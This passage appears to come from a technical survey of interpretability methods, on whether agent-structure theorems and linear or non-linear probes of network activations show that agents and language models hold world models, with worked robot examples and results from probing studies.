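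The recoding can be any function that loses no information, so a linear probe can fail to read the recoded memory. Suppose two robots must remember whether the charger is on the left (0) or the right (1), and whether the kitchen door is open (0) or closed (1). Each robot stores two numbers. Robot A stores the two facts directly. Robot B's second number is the door's value, and its first number is 1 if exactly one of the two facts is 1 and 0 otherwise.

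| Charger | Door | A's memory | B's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | open | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| left | closed | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| right | open | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| right | closed | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each robot's memory can be computed from the other's, and both robots can act perfectly. A linear probe can read the charger's side from A's first number. In B's memory, the charger is on the right when the two numbers differ, and no weighted sum with a cut-off separates the rows where they differ from the rows where they match. The best linear probe on B's memory gets three of the four rows right, or 75 percent if they are equally common. B's later computation can still recover the charger's side if it includes a non-linear step.

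Linear probes have a better guarantee just before a network's output. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two networks compute identical output scores by a linear step from their final internal states, then an invertible linear map, plus perhaps a constant shift, connects those states. The proof requires that the states span the whole space and that the output step not discard any direction. Whatever a linear probe can read from one network's final layer, another linear probe can therefore read from the other's. Robot B's code could not replace robot A's at that point without changing the scores. Nayebi's convergence result makes a much weaker assumption, that the agents agree on confident bets, so it permits much stranger recodings.

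Trained agents may not satisfy the minimality assumption. In a game with two slot machines whose odds never change, the belief depends only on how many wins and losses each machine has produced, not on their order. A minimal memory would discard the order. But Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* that recurrent agents can play such games almost optimally without learning the compact belief state. They trained maps in both directions between the agents' internal states and the ideal beliefs, and tested whether each could replace the other. Agents that also learned to predict their next observations and rewards had internal states closer to the ideal beliefs, even when both kinds of agent played optimally.

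Two agents whose memories keep distinctions that Theorem 5 does not require can both satisfy the theorem, even if their memories are not recodings of each other. For example, only one of them might remember the order of wins and losses.

### Probabilities that yes-or-no bets do not reveal

An agent can bet perfectly without its bets revealing the probabilities behind them. Nayebi's Proposition 1 proves this with a hidden coin that lands heads with probability r > 1/2. The coin is tossed before the agent's first observation, which shows nothing about the result. After that, whatever the agent does, it sees only 0s if the coin landed heads and only 1s if it landed tails.

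Before the first move, every test succeeds with probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1, depending on which of the two runs counts as success. The best bet is yes exactly when the run of 0s counts as success. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so no collection of yes-or-no bets can distinguish the two environments. An agent that faces only these bets doesn't need to store r, so a probe for r might fail even if the agent bets perfectly.

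*Threshold bets* remove this ambiguity. Instead of betting for or against a test, the agent chooses between the test and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. Suppose the evaluator offers ten lotteries, with chances 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent prefers a test with success probability 0.9 to nine of them, and one with success probability 0.6 to six. The fraction of lotteries it turns down is an estimate of the probability. For K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi's Theorem 3 gives

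average squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.15.

With threshold bets, more kinds of forgetting also increase regret. If an agent has the same memory state after a history where a test has probability 0.9 and one where it has probability 0.6, its choices give the same estimate for both. The average squared error is then at least 0.15², and with a hundred lotteries the average regret must be at least 0.011. Nayebi does not state this consequence, but it follows from the proof. The information a probe should be able to find therefore depends on which questions the agent has to answer well.

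A predictive state describes the agent's prospects after one history, but does not by itself specify how those prospects change as the agent acts. Nayebi's Theorem 4 also recovers these changes, under stronger assumptions. It requires a finite list of core tests and, for each combination of an action and an observation, a fixed matrix that converts the tests' current success probabilities into the probabilities that the action produces the observation and each test then succeeds. If the agent does well enough on threshold bets after a suitable set of histories, an evaluator can calculate the matrices from its choices. The matrices are a dynamics model of observations, but the calculation uses only the agent's choices and does not locate the matrices in its memory.

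### An agent that cannot see where it is

Goals can also refer to states the agent never sees. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes uses the same goals as Richens and colleagues, which concern the true state, but gives the agent only observations. His Theorem 3 shows that the agent's policy still reveals the transition function.

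Suppose someone tapes over the robot's camera and then offers it the earlier bets on driving east from the kitchen doorway. The robot can no longer navigate to the doorway, but the goals have no deadline, so a robot that moves at random will eventually make all ten attempts, even if it can't tell that it has. Each attempt is as likely to succeed as before.

The robot's only informed choice is its opening move, which places its bet. It then moves at random, and no policy could do better. An optimal blind robot therefore places the same eleven bets as an optimal sighted robot, and an observer can recover the same estimate of 0.65.

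Randomness helps an agent that lacks information. Cifuentes gives an example in which two states look identical but reaching the goal requires a different action in each. An agent that follows a fixed rule based only on the current observation repeats one action forever and never reaches the goal, whereas an agent that moves at random reaches it with certainty. His error bound for agents that randomize, with or without full observation, is looser than the one for deterministic agents. For a true probability of 0.7 and a hundred attempts, it limits the error to about 0.07 if the agent is optimal and 0.11 if its regret is at most 0.4.

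The blind robot only needs to remember whether it has made its first move, so a probe for its position could fail completely, even though an observer could work out from its policy how every action changes its position. Being able to recover a dynamics model from an agent's behaviour therefore does not imply that the agent has a decodable state representation.

Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that the robot can achieve a goal without knowing it. He traces this to how the goals are phrased. If they referred to observations instead, a robot whose camera always shows black would succeed or fail regardless of the transition probabilities. The same policies would then be optimal in every flat, so one could not learn anything about this particular flat from the policy. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long, because wandering at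 random would no longer be optimal.

This explains an apparent conflict with Nayebi, who holds that low regret under partial observation does not generally determine the underlying transition function, since different hidden dynamics can look the same to the agent. Nayebi's bets depend on what the agent observes, while Cifuentes's depend on facts that only an outsider may be able to check. Either could fit a trained agent, because a simulator might base rewards on a true state hidden from the agent or only on what the agent can see.

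Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover when goals refer to observations that are only partly informative. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, partly answer this for environments that return to a starting point, so that an evaluator can recreate a history and question the agent repeatedly. They show that an agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. That model need not include the hidden states that a researcher labels for a probe.

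## How much of a probe's success comes from the probe

A probe is a trained model too, so its accuracy depends both on what the activations contain and on what the probe can compute from them. Suppose the first layer of the robot's network only copies the camera image. A powerful enough probe trained on that layer could learn to recognise rooms from their pictures and name the robot's square almost perfectly, even though the network had computed nothing about the robot's location.

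### Training and scoring a probe

Before training a probe, the researcher freezes the network so that its activations cannot change. A linear probe then converts its weighted sums of an activation vector h, one for each possible label y, into probabilities:

p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With 64 activations and 25 squares, the probe has 1,625 adjustable numbers. A multilayer probe first passes the activations through one or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, it has about 90,000 adjustable numbers and can compute far more complicated functions.

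The usual score for a probe that predicts labels is its accuracy on new examples. For a probe that predicts a quantity, such as the distance to the charger, the usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the quantity. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

The test examples have to be separate from the training examples. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, so a probe trained on one could get the other right by memorising the first. The same problem arises with the written reasoning of language models, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) therefore divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe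 trained on the other four. But careful splitting doesn't solve the problem of the copied camera image, because a probe that has learned to recognise rooms will also recognise them on new drives.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing what a probe can learn when the labels are arbitrary. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. The right tag can depend on context, as with "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love dogs". Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in the context of its sentence.

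The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. If "love" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. No linguistic rule predicts these tags, so a probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorise the tag. It can still succeed on new sentences, as long as their words occurred in training. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

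| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but 21.6 points better on random tags. Its small advantage on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

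The linear probe's 71.2 percent accuracy on random tags shows only that it can memorise a great deal when a task requires it. It doesn't show how much of the probe's 97 percent accuracy on real tags came from memorising, so selectivity doesn't measure how much of that accuracy is due to the probe and how much to the network.

Suppose the robot's camera can see 100 different pictures, one for each combination of 25 squares and four headings. A matching control task would assign each picture a random square. If a probe learns these random assignments as easily as the real ones, its success at predicting the real squares is weak evidence that the network has organised the pictures by location.

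Some later controls shuffle the labels completely. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies networks trained on tasks such as matching brackets, swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. The control probes were only as accurate as position in the sequence alone allows, while probes for the real labels were between 94 and 100 percent accurate, so position doesn't explain the real probes' success. This control reveals less about expressivity, because no probe can predict unrelated labels for new sequences. Hewitt and Liang's control tests memorisation because the same words recur. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), the control probe takes the true state as its input instead of any model's activations, so it cannot measure how easily a probe can memorise labels from a particular network's activations.

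### The objection that processing cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the attempt to separate what a probe reads from what it learns. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

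Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees the activations. A probe's average loss over the whole population of examples can't be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of H(T | R), and deliberately choosing a weaker probe makes the estimate worse.

Using their theorem, one can then predict the result of an ideal probe. A network computes its activations R from an input S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two inputs produce the same activations, one could in principle compute the input from the activations, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) and the two quantities are equal.

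The condition is easy to meet because lists of real numbers, such as the memory states in Nayebi's aliasing theorem, almost never coincide exactly. If it holds for the robot, its activations contain exactly as much information about its square as the camera image does, even before training. An unrestricted probe's success would then be evidence about how distinctive the rooms look, but not about the network.

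Pimentel and colleagues also object to rewarding selectivity. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

In their own experiments, Pimentel and colleagues trained the best probes they could on BERT, another language model, in eleven languages. For English part-of-speech tags, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT's activations, and to 0.39 with a fixed vector for each word that ignored the rest of the sentence. In six languages, the fixed vectors did slightly better than BERT's activations. In theory they can't, because one can recover the word from the activations. The researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from limited data. Even their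 best probes' results therefore depended partly on how easily the probes could extract the information, and they end the paper by recommending that researchers define and measure this ease.

### Measuring the ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations by the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and repeat the process until the receiver has every label. Well-predicted labels take few bits to send, so the message is short if the probe learns to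 predict the labels from few examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 labels for the robot's square. An uncompressed label takes log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. If the probe predicts well after 100 examples, so that each later label takes 0.1 bits, the whole message takes about 1,450 bits. If it does no better than guessing for the first 5,000 examples and then predicts equally well, the message takes about 23,700 bits. The final accuracy could be the same in both cases.

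Voita and Titov also use a second code, in which the sender transmits a description of the probe's weights along with the compressed labels, so a complicated probe lengthens the message. The two codes gave similar results on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the first layer above the word vectors, this probe was 97.5 percent accurate on real tags and 91.9 percent accurate on random ones, but the message in the second code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent against 93.7), but their message was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Across ten probe designs, the real tags always had the shorter message on this layer, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the designs.

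Probes on models of physical scenes can show a similar pattern. In *PhyLatent* (2026), linear probes trained on all the available examples read the physical state from two models with R² values of 0.874 and 0.744. With one percent of the examples, the values were 0.610 and 0.268. Both models contained much of the information, but one made it far easier to learn to read. (The better model had used related physical quantities as training targets, so its advantage is unsurprising.)

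Another approach is to define information relative to a reader with limited abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a class V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, it is R² multiplied by the variance of Y. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, which may determine an enemy's plans completely but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption adds no mutual information, but it does add usable information.

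The two robots that remember the charger's side and the door's position illustrate this. Robot A stores the charger's side directly, while robot B stores two numbers that differ when the charger is on the right. If the four combinations are equally common, both memories contain one bit of ordinary information about the charger. A linear probe that predicts probabilities gets one usable bit from A's memory and none from B's, because its best option on B is to predict 50 percent every time. A linear cut-off can get three of B's four cases right, but a probe that made those predictions confidently would lose more on the fourth case than it gained on the others. If a later layer of B's network converts B's code into A's, the usable information rises from zero to one bit.

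This is compatible with Pimentel and colleagues' theorem. A network can't add information about the robot's square to what the camera provides, but it can put that information into a form that a simpler function can extract. The result depends on the class V, and no choice of V is neutral. For claims about agents, a sensible choice is the kind of function that the rest of the network can compute, because the information can affect the agent's actions only through the rest of the network.

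### Untrained networks and raw inputs

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by repeating a control task on the language model GPT-2 after resetting its weights to random values. The multilayer probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent, and the linear probe's from 48.8 to 35.8 percent. If accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have stayed about the same.

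The labels are random, but the probe still has to identify each word from the network's activations, and the trained network makes words easier to identify. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the network. Comparing two probes on the same activations is still reasonable, but a difference in selectivity between two networks or two layers may only reflect how easily a probe can identify the words. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

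The same experiment also provides an *untrained-network baseline*, which shows how much of a probe's accuracy depends on training the network. On real tags, the linear probe was 89.6 percent accurate with the trained GPT-2 and 38.8 percent with one with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3 percent on their untrained network, less than a percentage point below its accuracy on ELMo's first layer. But only the part of their network that combines words into sentences was untrained, and it received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. This probably explains most of the difference between the two baselines, so anyone reporting an untrained baseline needs to specify which weights were random.

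Two networks with similar probe accuracy can differ much more in message length. In a comparison by Voita and Titov, which also kept the trained word vectors, probes were 97.8 percent accurate on the trained network and 95.7 percent on the random one. The block-by-block messages took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

An untrained baseline matters less for the theorems than for claims about learning. Nayebi's aliasing result requires a competent agent's memory to keep certain distinctions, whether they come from training or from the architecture. If a random recurrent network already remembers the sign at the front door, a successful probe for the sign does not show that the robot learned to remember it from training, but the robot's memory still contains it.

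An *input baseline* is a probe of the same kind trained on the raw input instead of the activations. The picture at the junction is always the same, so a probe trained on it can only guess which side the sign showed. If a probe on the activations does better, it must be using information the network has kept. This advantage would disappear if the baseline were trained on the whole history of pictures, because that history includes the sign. The choice of baseline depends on the claim being tested, which here is about memory.

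A probe can also succeed by using cues in the raw inputs that the researcher hasn't noticed. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model has already seen the questions in a test. Seen and unseen questions may differ in wording, so the method requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a probe both a baseline and the activations, then measure what the activations add. With fixed word vectors as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information remained accessible in deeper layers than earlier methods had indicated.

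### When random features are enough

Even a highly accurate linear probe may reveal little about how a network organises its information. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They drew two hidden numbers between −1 and 1, which could stand for the robot's coordinates, and converted them into 256 random cosine waves. A network with random weights turned these into a list of features. Only the linear probe was trained, yet it recovered the two numbers almost perfectly once the network had about 100 features.

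Each random feature is a different curved function of the coordinates. A weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function, including the coordinates themselves. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth facts, a linear probe can reach any desired accuracy given enough random features, and that the number of features required grows in proportion to the number of facts.

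They contrast this case with what they call a *linear world model*, in which the facts account for most of the variation in the activations. Their definition concerns how the activations encode chosen facts and does not require a model of how the world changes. They propose three diagnostics to distinguish the two cases.

*Reverse predictivity* uses a linear formula to predict the activations from the facts, whereas a probe predicts the facts from the activations. Its R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the facts explain. Suppose a network stores the robot's two coordinates in two numbers and unrelated information in eight others, all with equal variance. A linear probe reads the coordinates perfectly, but the reverse score is only 0.2. In the simulation, the random network's reverse score also levelled off near 0.2. Networks with 1,024 features that learned to report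 the coordinates scored 0.99 if training penalised large weights and 0.78 if it did not. The forward probe's R² was about 1 for all of them.

*Spectral concentration* measures how well a linear formula predicts, from the facts, the position along each of the directions in which the activations vary most. It uses as many directions as there are independent facts. The *out-of-distribution* test trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another, for example on coordinates further from the centre than any in the training data. Both tests distinguished trained from random networks well when the networks were small. But with 1,024 features, the random network scored 0.71 on spectral concentration and 0.89 on the out-of-distribution test, so reverse predictivity gave the clearest separation.

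Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six trained vision transformers, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. One of them, DINOv3-B/16, produces 768 numbers. On drawings of people and animals, linear probes read the positions from it with an average R² of 0.88. Probes on an untrained copy scored 0.33, or 0.66 after the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights. An untrained baseline can therefore look weak because the probe's settings do not suit it. The reverse scores were 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained copy.

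The maximum reverse score is the share of the activations' variance that lies in their leading directions, again taking as many directions as there are independent facts. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained DINOv3 reached 35 percent of this maximum and the untrained copy 5 percent. When the researchers trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, the average correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Training had organised the information about position, but the model was still far from a linear world model. On two other sets of images, the trained DINOv3 had better forward scores than its untrained copy but worse reverse scores, so the results also depend on the images and the chosen facts.

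These vision models describe images and have no goals or actions, so they aren't agents and the premises of the agent-structure theorems don't apply to them. The experiments show how to interpret a successful probe, but learning how agents organise their activations would require repeating the experiments on agents.

A fact can have a low reverse score and still be important to an agent. Suppose one of the robot's 64 activations records the sign at the front door and the others vary independently by the same amount. The sign then explains 1/64 of the variance (about 1.6 percent), though the robot's turn at the junction may depend entirely on it. The ceiling is also 1/64, so the sign reaches 100 percent of it. If another activation tracked the brightness of the room and had ten times the variance, the sign would reach only 10 percent of the ceiling, even though the robot stored and used it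 in the same way. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based scores underweight facts like this, and that a fact encoded along a curve also scores low. They conclude that low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen facts, but high scores don't prove that one exists.

### Interpreting success and failure

Suppose a linear probe, applied when the robot is at the junction, is right on 95 percent of new mornings about which side the sign showed. The same probe gets 50 percent from the current picture and 60 percent from an untrained copy of the network, and it can't learn random labels for the routes by which the robot reached the junction. The robot's activations therefore contain the sign's message after the sign is out of view, in a form that a weighted sum can read, and training has made it easier to read. This result holds for mornings like those in the test.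 It shows that the activations contain a fact about the current state, but not whether they contain how the robot's moves change the world or whether the robot's turn depends on that fact.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. They accept probes as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that a model uses the information. They also warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent.

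A failed linear probe shows only that its training did not find a weighted sum of those activations that predicts the fact. The fact may be in another layer, or the probe may have had too few examples. The network may also encode the fact non-linearly, as in robot B's memory or the magnitude code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from language models more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

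When a linear probe does poorly, the network may still encode the information non-linearly, and a stronger probe can partly test for this. In *Refit the Probe*, a probe with a hidden layer did no better than a linear one on some of the networks where the linear probe had done poorly. In one layer, it scored 0.525 and the linear probe scored 0.560. This makes a non-linear code less likely, but only if a probe of that size could have learned the code from the available data.

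An agent's behaviour can provide better evidence than a second probe. If the robot turns the right way at the junction nearly every morning, its memory must distinguish the two messages, and its later layers can extract the distinction, even if no probe has. A failed probe would then show that the researcher had looked in the wrong place or for the wrong kind of encoding. If the robot turned the wrong way half the time, the failed probe could instead mean that the robot had forgotten the sign.

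## Whether a readable state amounts to a model of how the world changes

A probe can pass all of these checks and still not read the transition function that Richens and colleagues recover in their main theorem. A probe for the robot's position outputs one square at a time, while the transition function covers every move from every square, including moves the robot never makes.

### A number that never changes

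Suppose an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. Its input is a list of 25 numbers, with a 1 for the square it occupies and 0 for the others, and the first layer of its network turns this list into 64 activations. Before training, the weights are random, so each square produces its own random list of activations. These 25 lists are almost certainly linearly independent, so for each square some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 on that square's list and 0 on the other 24. A linear probe can therefore read the agent's position perfectly from the untrained network.

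Now suppose that every move succeeds with probability 0.8, on every square and in every episode (one run of the task), and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. To find out whether the network has learned this number, a researcher trains a linear probe on the activations h:

p̂ = a·h + b

Training can set every weight in a to zero and the constant b to 0.8. The probe then always outputs 0.8 and makes no errors on new data, but it would do equally well on any other network or on random noise. R² is at least undefined in this case, which is a sign of the problem, because the error and the variance are both zero.

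The network may still have learned the number. A fact that never changes doesn't need to appear in the activations, because training can build it into the weights, which are the same on every run. An agent with the number in its weights could place all of Richens and colleagues' bets correctly, and their procedure would recover roughly 0.8. A probe trained on this one grid could not distinguish that agent from one that hadn't learned the number.

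Decoding the success rate becomes informative if the rate varies between episodes. Suppose each episode has its own rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent has to infer it from how often its moves succeed. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an agent in an unknown environment can need its history even if it sees the full state, because past transitions help to identify the dynamics.

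After k successes in n attempts, the best estimate of the rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the highest R² a probe can achieve is n/(n + 2), which is 0 at the start of an episode, 0.83 after ten attempts and 0.96 after fifty. If a probe's R² on new episodes follows this curve, the network must be keeping a tally of its successes or something equivalent. If the agent also has to bet on whether its next move will succeed, Nayebi's aliasing theorem implies that its memory must distinguish histories with many successes from histories with few.

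The success rate is now both a parameter of the transition function and a hidden fact about the current episode, like the message on the sign at the front door. So a probe can read part of the dynamics if that part varies between episodes. But the decoded number is only one parameter of the transition function. The researcher supplies the rest, such as the facts that "east" means one square to the right and that walls block movement.

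### Conditions for a non-trivial world model

Li and colleagues anticipate some of these trivial cases. Their basic definition requires a simple function g of the network's activations to match a simplified description of the world. They then add conditions that relate this model to the network's input x and its output. The first part of the network computes the activations z = f₁(x), and the rest computes the output f₂(z).

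| Condition | Requirement | The grid agent's position |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No simple function of x gives the same result as g(f₁(x)) | Fails, because the input lists the position |
| Emergent | No simple function of the output gives the same result as g(z) | Passes if the output is only a direction |
| Causal | For some aspect h of the output, h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)) | Passes if the chosen direction depends on the encoded position |
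| Causally complete | f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) | Passes only if nothing else, such as the destination, affects the output |

The last two conditions require the computation to *factor through* the model, meaning that g(z) alone determines one aspect of the output, or all of it. The causal condition also requires that aspect to vary, which excludes a network that always gives the same output. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a causally complete model inside ChatGPT, but think it possible to find one in networks trained on small mathematical tasks.

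The "learned" condition formalizes the input baseline. It excludes the constant 0.8, since a constant function of the input does as well as the probe. It can also exclude more impressive findings. Suppose a network receives only the angle of a swinging pendulum, whose full state is its angle and its speed. Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity generally determine the state of an n-dimensional system. Five readings of the angle are therefore generally enough, so the input already determines the pendulum's state before the network computes anything.

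Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their four conditions. A readable state can therefore meet all four without being a model of how the world changes. For example, a robot with a single destination might steer by fixed rules based on the square it recognises. Its encoded position can be learned, emergent, causal and even causally complete, although nothing in the robot represents where any move would lead.

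A second formal definition also omits actions. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) defines learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the network's data, up to a simple transformation. It proves that a bias towards simple solutions doesn't favour recovering these variables when there is only one task, but can do so when many tasks depend on them. As in the theorems about agents, the result depends largely on variety in the tasks, but what the network learns is still a state representation.

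### Probes that predict the next state

A researcher looking for dynamics could give a probe both the activations and an action, and train it to predict the next state. But the training labels come from the environment, so the probe can learn the dynamics from them. The grid agent has only 100 combinations of square and move. Once a flexible probe can read the square, it needs to see each combination only a few times to learn where it usually leads, and it would then succeed even on an untrained network. A linear probe that predicts coordinates would also get most moves right, because moving east adds the same amount to the agent's column wherever it starts, except where a wall blocks it.

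*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a decoder can contribute. In its experiment, a language model with frozen weights, Qwen2.5-7B, read stories in which people walk between rooms and pick up or drop objects. Decoders then predicted the location of each object after every sentence. For example, if Mary picks up a football and walks into the kitchen, the football is in the kitchen too, although no sentence states this.

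A linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence was right 42.0 percent of the time. A second decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, then applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. Its accuracy was 46.2 percent. Liu then added learned transitions, which used the activations for each sentence to determine whether a person's location or an object's holder changed. Accuracy rose to 98.1 percent, and it was still 97.3 percent when the decoder could use only the sentences read so far.

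The activations were the same in all three cases. With transitions, the decoder placed people correctly 98.7 percent of the time, against 50.9 percent without them. This suggests that the activations Liu used mainly identify the event each sentence describes, and that the decoder did much of the tracking of consequences. Someone who saw only the 98.1 percent figure might credit the language model with that tracking.

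In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tried to control for the possibility that a probe might learn the transitions itself. OpenVLA is a network with 7 billion parameters, trained by imitating demonstrations, that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They summarised each scene by averaging the network's initial encodings of the image patches, and trained probes to predict how this summary would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the summaries alone. The best probes with access to activations from later layers beat this baseline at every time span and on all four sets of tasks. The researchers interpret this as evidence of an internal world model.

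A simpler explanation is that OpenVLA's activations encode the action it is about to take, such as closing the gripper. They probably do, because the last layers have to output that action. This information helps a probe predict the next image, but a probe on the summary alone does not receive it directly. A baseline that received both the summary and the chosen action would help to separate the two explanations. Molinari and colleagues also study only what happens under OpenVLA's own policy, whereas a transition function must also cover actions that OpenVLA would not take.

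Data from an agent's own behaviour can distort results for state probes too, since a competent agent may spend most of its time in a few states. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this by scoring each probe on the fraction of the possible improvement it achieves over always guessing the most common state. If one state occurs 80 percent of the time, a probe with 90 percent accuracy scores only 0.5. The paper also repeats the probing on data from random play, and it uses "recovers the state" to mean only that the state is linearly readable.

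A better test for dynamics would require predictions that the probe cannot have memorised. Suppose bookcases block different doorways in different episodes, and the robot has already driven into some of the bookcases. The researcher trains a next-state probe on some arrangements and tests it on others. The probe may have learned that bookcases stop robots, but it must read from the activations which doorways are blocked in a new arrangement. As with the varying success rate, the test works because part of the dynamics differs between episodes.

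### Taxi routes through an impossible city

A network can also encode the current state but connect states incoherently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey had a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the network learned to predict the next direction. The true map had 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

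All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their preferred next turns were legal, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the last layer. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97 percent of the pairs of places it had not seen together.

But predicting a legal next turn is weak evidence that a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states. They prove that a network whose next-step predictions are always correct has recovered the whole system of states and transitions, but one that is nearly always correct may have recovered very little of it.

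They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The *compression* score measures how often the network also treats the same continuations as possible after both. A continuation counts as possible for the network if it gives each turn a probability above 1 percent. For routes that differ in intersection or destination, *distinction precision* is the share of the differences the network draws between their possible continuations that are real, and *distinction recall* is the share of the real differences that it draws.

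| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

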